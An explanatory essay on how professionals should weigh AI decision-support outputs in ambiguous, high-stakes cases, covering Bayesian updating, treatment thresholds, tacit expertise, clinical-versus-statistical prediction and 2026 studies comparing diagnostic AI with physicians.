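# When experts should use AI in ambiguous, high-stakes decisions

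## Ambiguous cases and the choices an expert has when AI gives an answer

AI decision support is software that gives professionals a prediction or recommendation about a case but leaves the decision to them. Doctors use it to estimate the chance of a disease, judges see scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending, and social workers see scores for the danger to a child. In much of this work, the evidence is thin or conflicting, and mistakes do serious harm. People disagree about how much weight the software's answer deserves in such cases.

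Suspected urinary tract infection is an everyday example. A patient sees a family doctor about pain when urinating. A laboratory culture would show whether bacteria are the cause, but it takes two to four days, and the doctor has to decide now whether to prescribe antibiotics. Antibiotics work against bacterial infections but are useless or inappropriate for many other conditions with similar symptoms, such as fungal infections. An untreated bacterial infection can lead to sepsis, while needless prescriptions expose patients to side effects and help bacteria become resistant.

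*AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI tool for this decision. It uses the patient's past consultations, diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and hospital stays, along with today's result from a dipstick (a quick urine test strip), to predict whether the culture will be positive or negative. The doctor has seen the patient and heard how the symptoms began. Some of what she learned is private information, meaning relevant facts that the expert has and the model does not. Suppose she puts the chance of infection at 50%, and the tool then predicts a positive culture.

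### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

A doctor can be unsure in more than one way. Under risk, the doctor doesn't know the outcome but knows the odds, as with a drug that helps one patient in three. Under uncertainty, in the narrow sense used here, nobody knows the answer yet, but a later test, such as the urine culture, will settle it.

Ambiguity is harder to define. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, so no set of probabilities fits both. Ellsberg's explanation was that people consider both the estimate and the quality of the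 information behind it, including how much there is, how reliable it is and how far it agrees. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when there is plenty of information, "particularly where there is conflicting opinion and evidence".

Professionals often face ambiguous cases, in which the evidence supports more than one reading and competent experts disagree. For example, two social workers may read the same file, and one may see a mother's missed appointments as a sign of neglect while the other attributes them to her night shifts. *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* (Frost, 2026) gives the medical example of a patient with weight loss and mild anaemia who may or may not have a serious illness, and for whom even the list of possible illnesses is open.

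The urinary infection is mostly a matter of uncertainty, since the culture will settle it. It is ambiguous to the extent that two good doctors make different estimates from the same vague symptoms. This distinction matters for AI because developers can check an infection tool against thousands of cultures, but no comparable test exists for the social worker's file. Somebody has to choose the ground truth, the answer that counts as correct when developers train or score the system.

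### What the expert can do with the answer

The doctor can follow the AI's positive result and prescribe antibiotics, override it and send the patient home without them, or combine it with her own view. Combining sometimes follows a fixed rule, and *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compares two simple ones. Under the first, the doctor treats only if her own judgment and the AI's result both point to the disease, which reduces false alarms and can help when the disease is rare. Under the second, she treats if either does, which reduces missed cases and can help when the disease is common. When the answer is a number, combining can also produce one that neither the expert nor the AI gave. For example, a social worker who rates the danger to a child at 3 out of 10 and sees an AI score of 7 may settle on 5.

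The expert can also look for more evidence. Frost lists the usual ways to do this, including a fuller history, further tests, a second opinion, an early follow-up visit, a trial of treatment and waiting. These have limits, because more data can bring incidental findings instead of clarity, and a judge with a defendant in court may not have time to wait. Finally, the expert can hand the case over to a specialist or to the AI. An institution can set the handover to the AI in advance through selective automation, a rule under which the AI decides some cases alone and experts decide the rest.

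Once the correct answer is known, each accepted or rejected output falls into one of four cells. The table uses the names from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

| | Expert accepts the output | Expert rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) |
| **AI output is wrong** | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

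Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right or giving too little weight to output that is informative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that scoring people this way doesn't show whether an expert who accepts a correct answer recognised that it was correct or already held the same opinion. To separate the two, researchers have to record what the expert thought before seeing the output.

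The table also classifies decisions by their results, so a doctor who follows a prediction that is right two times in three counts as over-relying in a third of those cases, even if following it was the most sensible choice each time.

Most decision support aims for complementarity, where the expert and the AI together do better than either alone. This depends on how well the expert can tell when to defer. Suppose a doctor alone gets 70 of 100 cases right and the tool gets 80. Both are right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the tool is right in 20 and the doctor in 10. If the doctor defers in 16 of those 20 and keeps her own answer in 8 of those 10, the pair gets 60 + 16 + 8 = 84 right, which is complementarity. If she cannot tell the two groups apart and defers half the time, the pair gets 60 + 10 + 5 = 75, which is better than the doctor alone but worse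 than the tool.

If the expert keeps the shared answer whenever she and the AI agree, the pair beats the AI exactly when, among the cases on which they first disagreed, corrective overriding is more frequent than detrimental overriding. The pair beats the expert exactly when, among those same cases, correct adherence is more frequent than detrimental adherence. Checking either condition requires the true answers, so, as *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out, nobody can tell at the moment of decision whether the pair has achieved complementarity, which means beating both the expert and the AI. Complementarity is also only relative to how well each performs alone, so a weak expert and a weak model can achieve it and still make bad decisions.

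### How far one prediction should move the doctor

For a tool that returns only positive or negative results, sensitivity is the probability of a positive result in someone who has the disease, and specificity is the probability of a negative result in someone who does not. Huang and colleagues gave their tool a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

If the doctor's estimate of 50% is sound, 500 of every 1,000 patients given that estimate have an infection. Of those 500, 400 get a positive result and 100 a negative one. Of the 500 without an infection, 200 get a positive result and 300 a negative one. A positive result therefore raises the probability of infection from 50% to about 67%, because 400 of the 600 patients who get one are infected. A negative result lowers it from 50% to 25%, because 100 of the 400 patients who get one are infected.

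Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for any starting point (the "prior"). In terms of odds it reads:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3 for a negative result. A positive result therefore doubles the odds of infection, and a negative result divides them by three. The negative result is more informative because 40% of patients without an infection get a positive result, whereas only 20% of patients with an infection get a negative one.

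The prior matters as much as the tool. If the prior is 10%, a positive result from the same tool raises the probability of infection only to about 18%, so the patient is still probably not infected.

Ambiguity also comes from the prior. Suppose two equally competent doctors start at 30% and 70%. A positive result moves them to about 46% and 82%, and a negative result moves them to about 13% and 44%. They still differ after using the tool flawlessly, though a negative result would at least put both below even odds.

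The multiplication works only if the doctor's prior and the tool's output do not rest on the same evidence. The tool in the example already uses the dipstick result, so a doctor who raises her estimate because of the dipstick and again because of the tool counts that result twice.

Many systems return a probability instead of a yes or no, and an expert should then ask whether those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match frequencies: of the cases given 70%, about 70% turn out true. A model that gave every patient the average rate of the disease would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show that a model can also rank patients well without being calibrated. If every estimate from a good cancer model were divided by 100,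 the model would still rank the patients in the right order, but a woman with a 95% chance of cancer would appear to have a chance below 1%.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

A 67% chance of infection does not yet settle whether to prescribe. That depends on what each kind of error costs. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, H the net harm of treating one who does not, and p the probability of disease. Treatment is the better bet when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Solving for p gives the treatment threshold, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write as:

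threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the doctor should prescribe after a positive result (67%) and hold off after a negative one (25%). If the benefit is four times the harm, perhaps because the patient is frail and an infection could spread quickly, the threshold drops to 20%, and she should prescribe whatever the result. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 75%, and she should hold off either way. So with a prior of 50%, this tool can change the right decision only when the threshold lies between 25% and 67%. A doctor who prescribes for the frail patient after a negative result may have given the AI's output full weight, even though she appears, in the table above, to have rejected it.

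The same reasoning shows for which patients a prediction is worth having. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out two cut-offs for the probability of disease, between which a test is worth doing. Below the lower cut-off, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, she should treat without testing. For the infection tool and a treatment threshold of 50%, the testing band runs from a prior of about 33%, where a positive result raises the probability to 50%, to a prior of 75%, where a negative result lowers it to 50%. The band is narrower if the test itself has risks or costs.

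Experts who agree on the probability may still disagree about which threshold to use. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between an extensive and a conservative operation. A common threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. If the model estimates a 20% chance, two of them could accept that estimate and still choose different operations. A more accurate model would not remove that disagreement, because it is about how bad each error is.

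### Four positions on what the expert should do

Some argue that the expert should make the decision, because experts have private information and tacit knowledge, which is skill they can't easily put into words. Others argue that experts should follow a model that is more accurate on average, because the exceptions they make will do more harm than good. The two camps disagree partly about which of the kinds of overriding described above is more common.

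A third view is that the expert should question the output before using it. *Critical Engagement* (2025), for instance, argues that medical AI should let practitioners understand how it arrives at a recommendation, so that they can decide whether to change their minds. The obstacle is opacity, which means that the user cannot see why the AI gave a particular answer. The fourth view is that an institution should decide beforehand which cases go to the AI and which go to people.

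Several open questions are empirical: whether experts know things that the model lacks, whether that knowledge improves their decisions, whether they can tell that an output is wrong before the truth is known, and which kinds of training, explanation or working routine strengthen or weaken that ability. Evidence alone will not settle what "correct" means when competent experts disagree, or who answers to the patient, the defendant or the family when the decision turns out badly.

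## The case for leaving the decision to the expert

Those who want experts to keep the decision in ambiguous cases build on the idea of tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot explain. Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how, or even with a wrong theory of how she does it.

### Skill that experts cannot put into words

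Polanyi's earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) distinguishes attending to something from relying on it. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the whole face and relies on details of the eyes and mouth that she could not list. Nobody can attend to a detail and rely on it at the same time, so a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. Listing the details doesn't reproduce the skill. The British police had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. Polanyi thought diagnosis worked the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students who have not learned to apply it at the bedside.

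The mathematician Stuart Dreyfus and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, described how people acquire such skill. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) uses driving as an example. A novice follows rules that require no experience, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver has too many signs to watch, so they choose a goal, such as getting round a bend safely, and ignore whatever is irrelevant to it. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to work out what to do, whereas an expert lifts their foot off the accelerator without deliberating. On this account, people need rules only until they can perceive whole situations as experts do.

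Dreyfus reports one small experiment in support. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, presumably because he recognised good moves without calculating. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) says that an expert nurse who knows a patient well can tell from his colour, his eyes or a tremor that his heart is about to stop, before the monitors show a change. This example would be stronger with a count of how often nurses had the same feeling about patients who were fine.

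Relying on perception rather than rules no longer distinguishes people from machines. Dreyfus compared the beginner to a computer following a program, but many AI systems now learn from examples, using patterns nobody has written down. Software recognises faces, and chess programs have beaten the best grandmasters since the late 1990s. An expert's inability to explain a judgement therefore doesn't show that a model could not reach it. The argument is incomplete without a premise about what the model has had a chance to learn from.

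### Cues that never reach the record

With that premise added, the argument has four steps:

1. In an ambiguous case, the recorded facts support more than one reading, so the right answer often turns on cues that nobody recorded, such as how a patient walked into the room or how a child reacted when his father spoke.
2. A model learns only from records, and it judges the present case only from what someone has entered about it.
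3. An expert who is present perceives those cues and has learned from earlier cases what they mean.
4. The expert can therefore tell the readings apart where the model cannot.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it, but researchers identified the cues by going through specific incidents with them. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model trained on the hospital's charts would probably have missed these cues.

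But the researchers then confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme for new staff. Once the cues were in words, a hospital could also record them and a model could learn from them. So the second step of the argument depends on what the records contain at a given time, and better records or a camera in the room can weaken it. Polanyi would have replied that such analysis is always incomplete, because a learner who knows all the parts of a skill must still work out how to combine them. That is less of an obstacle for a model that learns how to combine the parts from thousands of examples.

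The third step matters just as much, as the urinary infection example shows. Suppose a positive result from the AI tool has left the doctor at 67%, or odds of two to one. She then learns that the symptoms began the day after the patient changed soap. If this answer is four times as common among patients without an infection as among those with one, and is independent of everything the tool used, it cuts the odds to one to two and the probability to 33%. With a treatment threshold of 50%, one unrecorded fact has rightly reversed the decision. But if the answer is equally common in both groups, the probability is still 67%, and a doctor who decides against treatment has overridden a sound prediction. Experts can therefore benefit from a cue that the model lacks only if they know how much it should change the probability, and only data on real overrides can show how often they do.

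### Deciding what the problem is

Donald Schön (1983), in *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, described the work that professionals do before they have a problem to solve. Planners can use engineering to decide how best to build a road they have already chosen, but choosing which road to build mixes questions of geography, money and politics. If the finished road destroys a neighbourhood, the planners face uncertainty again. In such situations, Schön argued, professionals must name the things they will attend to and frame the context in which they attend to them. He contrasted a "high, hard ground", where research-based technique works, with a "swampy lowland" of confusing situations that contains the problems people care about most.

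The developers of a risk score have already decided what it should predict, such as whether a child will enter foster care. A social worker who traces a mother's missed appointments to her night shifts may conclude that the family's problem is childcare. Even a perfectly accurate score might not help her with that problem.

Schön also observed that formal computer models had worked in inventory control but had generally failed in housing policy and criminal justice. He was writing about the models of the 1960s and 1970s, so this is weak evidence about current systems. A language model can now suggest several framings of a case, but it works from a description in which the professional has already chosen what to mention. Experts can also frame a case badly. Schön warned that some professionals protect their confidence in a standard technique by relabelling a client who resists their help as,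 for example, a "problem tenant" or a "rebellious child".

### What the patient wants

Another argument for the expert is that the right treatment threshold would depend on what the patient values even if the model had every relevant fact. A 20% chance of cancer may justify an operation for one patient but not for another who dreads the operation more. Schön argued more generally that the techniques of applied research cannot resolve a conflict between goals.

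In *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) divide the diagnosis of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, into a prediction, which AI can supply, and a judgement, which belongs to the doctor. Of the 17 dermatologists they interviewed, 12 were keen to use AI, often because it would save time. All 17 said that the physician must make the final decision and take responsibility for it. They described diagnosis as understanding the whole picture of a patient, and one said that even a patient's anxiety might influence the final judgement.

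One dermatologist said that AI could never make the final diagnosis, but also that the safe course would be to remove a mole if AI called it a melanoma, even if the dermatologist thought it was harmless. This policy is sensible when missing a melanoma is far worse than removing a harmless mole. It also means that a positive result from the AI overrides the dermatologist's judgment, so a doctor can keep the final say and still let the AI decide many cases.

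None of the 17 dermatologists had used AI in clinical practice, and 11 worked at a private clinic where the interviewer was the operational director. The interviews record what these doctors believe about their work, but can't establish whether a doctor's judgement improves on the AI's. Göndöcs and Dörfler also noticed that the dermatologists assumed their patients would be reluctant to accept a diagnosis from AI, without asking them. That weakens the case for leaving the decision to the doctor if the case rests on what patients want.

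The claim has become more modest. In the workshop paper *AI in Medical Diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2023) wrote that AI cannot replace decision-makers and that this is not just a matter of time or of how far AI develops. The abstract of the 2024 article omits that sentence and states only that AI should not replace them. This position is easier to defend because a more accurate model would not refute it. But an argument from values does not give the doctor and patient a reason to doubt the 20% figure, only a reason to decide together whether it is high enough to operate.

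### Professional bodies and planners

Doctors' organisations have made a version of this view their policy. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, announced a position paper on AI in health care in *ACP Recommends AI Tech Should Augment Physician Decision-Making, Not Replace It* (2024). According to ecancer's *AI tech should augment physician decision making not replace it*, the College wants to limit AI to a supportive role in clinical decisions and prefers the term "augmented" intelligence. The American Medical Association also favours that term, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes. In the same position paper, the College warned that too much suspicion of AI might deprive patients and physicians of its benefits, Medical Economics reports. In another paper, on ethics, the College calls for local oversight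 of AI projects from beginning to end, with stricter duties where the clinical risk is higher, Psychiatric Times reported in August 2026.

These statements of principle from doctors' organisations don't show whether a doctor's supervision makes decisions more accurate. The epocrates article summarises a paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, which argues that supervision may sometimes make them less accurate.

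Outside medicine, some defend experts because they can explain what remains unknown. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes a study by Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell of two regional planning organisations in the western United States. Both used the same AI simulation to project the effects of policies 20 years ahead. Planners at one showed the public detailed 3D graphics and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences came to treat the pictures as reality and saw little need for the planners. Planners at the other limited the detail, used ordinary charts and kept their influence. The study examines planners' authority and doesn't show that the second organisation made better plans. A sceptic could read it as advice on how a profession can protect its position.

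### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein spent much of his on people whom it serves well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about experts and found that they mostly did not. Kahneman and Klein agree that skilled intuition requires two conditions:

- **A regular environment.** There must be stable relationships between cues that people can identify and what happens next. The outcome need not be certain. Poker qualifies, because good bets pay off over time.
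- **A chance to learn it.** The expert needs long practice with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

Confidence is no substitute for either. People tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repeats itself.

The neonatal nurse meets both conditions. Infection in infants very probably has early physical signs, the nurse sees many infants, and a blood test or the infant's condition soon shows whether she was right.

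A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial is in a much worse position. Whether the defendant reoffends depends partly on events over the following months that nobody in court can foresee. News of a new offence comes late and may go to a different judge, and if the defendant stays in jail, the judge can't find out whether the prediction was right. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists court judges, psychiatrists and stockbrokers among the professions in which experienced people performed poorly. So a judge's feeling that a defendant will reoffend deserves much less weight than a nurse's feeling that an infant is ill, even if the judge has more experience.

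Nurses and physicians appeared both on that list and on Shanteau's list of professions with expertise, because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An expert therefore has to ask whether she is skilled at the particular task. A family doctor who prescribes antibiotics and sees the patient recover may take this as proof that the patient had an infection, although the symptoms might have cleared up anyway. If she writes down her estimate of the chance of infection and compares it with the culture result a few days later, she gets the kind of feedback that builds skill.

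Feedback can even teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had picked out and his hunches came true.

An intuition that meets both conditions contains some skill, but a model may do better. Kahneman and Klein point out that experienced clinicians can outperform novices and still do worse than a simple statistical formula.

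### Rare and ambiguous cases

Rare cases fail the second condition almost by definition, since nobody gets much practice at them. Physicians sometimes meet diagnostic problems that are entirely new to them, and skill with common diseases doesn't automatically carry over to these. Dreyfus concedes that even an expert falls back on calculation in an unfamiliar situation. The model may do no better, because a rare case is also rare in its training data.

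One relevant strength of experts is recognising anomalous cases, which Klein regards as a mark of real expertise. He and Kahneman both think that people are better at noticing a break in a familiar pattern than at telling their own good intuitions from bad ones. A doctor's sense that "something doesn't fit" therefore deserves more weight than her hunch about which rare disease the patient has. It gives her a good reason to distrust a routine AI prediction and look for more evidence, but not to replace the prediction with a guess.

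Experts can see many ambiguous cases and still learn little from them, because the feedback is often ambiguous too. If a social worker removes a child from a family, she never learns what would have happened had the child stayed. If the child stays and no further report arrives, the family may have coped, or its problems may have gone unnoticed. After twenty years of such cases, two social workers could disagree as much as when they started, and each be more certain. However, Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to social workers' intuitions about a family, not to the facts they have found out. For example, a social worker can write down that the mother works nights, and a colleague can check it.

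## The case for following the model when it is more accurate

Psychologists have known for about 70 years that a simple formula can predict better than experienced clinicians. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. An expert can think the facts over, often with colleagues, or someone can put them into a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table, which always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In all but one, the rule was at least as accurate as the experts. He scored the exception for the experts, but its statistics later turned out to be inflated, and it should have counted as a tie.

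People who want experts to follow a more accurate model start from this evidence. They accept that the model will sometimes be wrong when the expert is right, but they argue that experts who try to pick out those cases will lose more accuracy than they gain.

### What the comparisons found

A 1943 study compared counsellors' predictions of new students' college grades with those of a simple equation. The counsellors read each student's test scores, an eight-page personal record and an interviewer's notes, and then talked to the student. The equation used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. It was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

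Many more studies followed. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) summarises a meta-analysis of 136 of them, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and bankruptcy. The meta-analysis counted one method as more accurate only when the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The rule was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The 8 studies had nothing obvious in common, so they don't identify a field where clinicians should trust their own judgment more. Training and experience made little difference.

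In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the rule used and more, and the rule never had more information than the clinicians. The meta-analysis also left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the hardest cases while the rule had to predict every one. So the clinicians gained little from their extra information. The totals can't show how the two compared on ambiguous cases alone, because each study averaged over easy and hard ones.

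Whether experts should follow the rule in the 64 ties is debatable. Grove and Meehl would follow it because it is cheaper, and Meehl once calculated that a hospital's case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The savings are a good reason for a parole board with thousands of files to use the rule, but a much weaker reason for a doctor with one patient to defer to it.

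### Why a fixed rule does so well

Experts lose accuracy partly because they give facts the wrong weight and partly because they apply their own weights inconsistently. Inconsistency does more harm than it appears to. Suppose a rule gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and a doctor applies the same rule in her head but reverses its answer in 10 cases at random. On average, she gets 72 of the other 90 cases right, but only 2 of the 10 she reverses, because the rule's answer was right in 8 of them. Her total is 74, so inconsistency alone loses her six correct answers.

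The weights matter less than one would expect. Properly fitted weights gave the best results in the meta-analysis, but Grove and Meehl cite research in which equal weights, and even randomly scrambled ones, did remarkably well.

A rule can also use what experts perceive. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the rule combined 30 items, many of them the kind of impression that psychiatrists form in interviews. It correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve. The psychiatrists' figures were 52% and 49%. This partly answers the argument from tacit knowledge, because the psychiatrist still has to notice that a patient is withdrawn, and the rule only determines how much weight that observation gets. But the rule cannot use cues that nobody has thought to put on the form.

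Grove and Meehl argue that group statistics matter even for a single patient, although some clinicians object that they treat individuals, not groups. They imagine a dictator forcing a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding one bullet and the other five. Any sane prisoner would consider the odds, even though he will play only once. Grove and Meehl concede that every patient belongs to many groups with different rates. A 75-year-old man's chance of dying within the year changes if he has a damaged heart valve, and changes again if he walks five miles a day. Nobody has a perfect way to choose the group, but a doctor who relies on experience also has to choose one.

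### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. A sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick to the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Each such fact is rare, but there are many different ones, and together they may affect a sizeable group of people.

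Experts see too many "broken legs", or exceptional facts that seem to justify overriding the rule. If experts were usually right when they disagreed with the rule, they would beat it overall. They rarely do, so Grove and Meehl conclude that their departures from it tend to be wrong. Strictly, this follows only for the studies in which the rule did better; in the ties, departures did about as much good as harm. Experts tend not to notice in either case, because they remember the times they corrected the rule and forget the times they introduced a mistake.

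Anyone can confirm a real broken leg by looking at the cast, and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans. Most supposed broken legs are harder to confirm, and their effects are less clear. A parole board that sets aside a prediction because a prisoner has "a supportive girlfriend" may misjudge both the girlfriend and how much she will help.

The likelihood ratio shows whether a new fact is strong enough to overturn the prediction. An 84% chance of going out is odds of about five to one. To bring it below 50%, a fact must be more than five times as common among people who stay home as among people who go out. A hip cast easily meets this threshold. If the sociologist learns only that Professor X looked tired at lunch, and looking tired is twice as common among people who stay home, the chance falls to 72% and the prediction should stand.

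Weaker evidence can justify departing from the model in ambiguous cases. If the doctor puts the chance of infection at 67% after using the infection tool, and her treatment threshold is 50%, a fact that is more than twice as common among uninfected patients as among infected ones is enough to reverse her decision. When the model's prediction is uncertain, doctors can therefore make more justified exceptions, but also more mistaken ones, because they seldom know how much more common a fact is in one group than in the other.

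Grove and Meehl also saw a gap in their own argument. Many disagreements between an expert and a rule come from the random inconsistency described above, not from special facts. If that inconsistency causes most of the experts' errors, their deliberate exceptions could be right more often than not, and forbidding them would make experts less accurate. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They provisionally advised experts to learn that the rule generally does better and to set a high threshold for departing from it. An expert who thinks her own exceptions are better than other people's can check by keeping a record of them. Grove and Meehl thought that a clerk could tally the results and that a few hundred cases would be enough.

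### From following the model to removing the supervisor

Meehl's rules were equations with a handful of inputs. An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 extends his conclusion to language models and goes further. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that AI alone is likely to give better care in cognitive tasks than physicians working with or without AI. It also argues that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, keeping a human in the loop to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

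As in the broken-leg case, a supervisor changes the result only by overriding the AI. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a doctor overrides it in 12. If she corrects 4 of its 10 errors and spoils 8 of its right answers, the total falls to 86. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to find, so she has to be more discerning. If the AI is right 99 times in 100, a doctor who overrides it at random spoils, on average, 99 right answers for every error she corrects.

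The sum counts all errors equally, but a hospital might consider some worse than others. If the 4 errors she caught would have killed patients and the 8 she introduced led to unnecessary blood tests, the hospital should keep her as a supervisor. The essay's claim about accuracy supports a claim about better care only if supervisors are no better at catching dangerous errors than harmless ones.

Emanuel and colleagues say that language models already rival or outperform licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out much of their evidence. In 159 simulated consultations, physician evaluators rated Google's AMIE system favourably for eliciting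 the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The essay's further claim, that human supervision makes the AI's results worse, relies mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that paired people with AI.

The essay makes an exception for radiology. According to epocrates, AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there, so the two work best together. This exception is consistent with the essay's argument, which applies only where AI is clearly more accurate. The essay also acknowledges a few recent studies in which physicians equalled or beat AI, including some on atypical cases. Those are relevant here because atypical cases are often ambiguous.

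Two of the four authors stand to gain if the argument succeeds. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, whose models produced several of the results. These interests don't change the results, but they are a reason to check how the authors chose their studies. A meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI. The authors dismissed it because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but one of their main pieces of evidence also came from an old model.

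In a randomised trial of GPT-4, the model alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who used it reached 76%. Those physicians did not do significantly better than physicians with only conventional resources. Several generations of models have since replaced GPT-4. The trial is also a limited test of supervision, because physicians consulted the model while they worked through a case, which is a different job from checking a finished AI diagnosis. It does show that doctors can have access to a more accurate model and still miss most of the benefit.

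### The tests of 2026

Newer tests are designed to be closer to clinical work, in which doctors don't start with a complete file. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested physicians and AI systems on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a short description and has to request each further finding from a separate AI system, which has the full case and reveals only what they ask for. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that discuss the case, choose questions and order tests. In the first version of the study, it diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, compared with about 20% for the physicians. But the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

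In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a larger version that let physicians use reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO was 83.2% accurate and generalist physicians 36.1% accurate on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On 325 cases from emergency department records, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests MAI-DxO chose would have cost an estimated third to half as much as those the physicians chose. The physicians scored higher than in the first version, which suggests that some of the original gap came from the conditions they worked under, but a large gap remains.

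The comparison still favors the system. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or medical teams would usually handle such complex cases, and the study did not test them. A hospital also would not need Microsoft's system to get most of this accuracy, because most of it comes from the underlying model. With only a short prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% on the complex cases by itself. The panel of agents added about four points and reduced the estimated cost by about $3,000 a case, but it brought no significant improvement on the emergency cases.

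A German team published a similar test in *Nature* in June 2026. Its system, MIRA, works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it can question patients, order tests, prescribe drugs and admit people. The team rebuilt more than 500 real emergency cases, and an AI system played each patient, answering from the documented history. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) explains that the physicians in the comparison used the same toolkit as MIRA, with 11 instruments and over 85,000 possible actions. On 311 cases, MIRA's diagnoses were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the physicians.

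Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) that MIRA's advantage over the doctors came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. MIRA and the doctors both did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, where the gap between them was also smallest. MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests, which might explain some of its lead.

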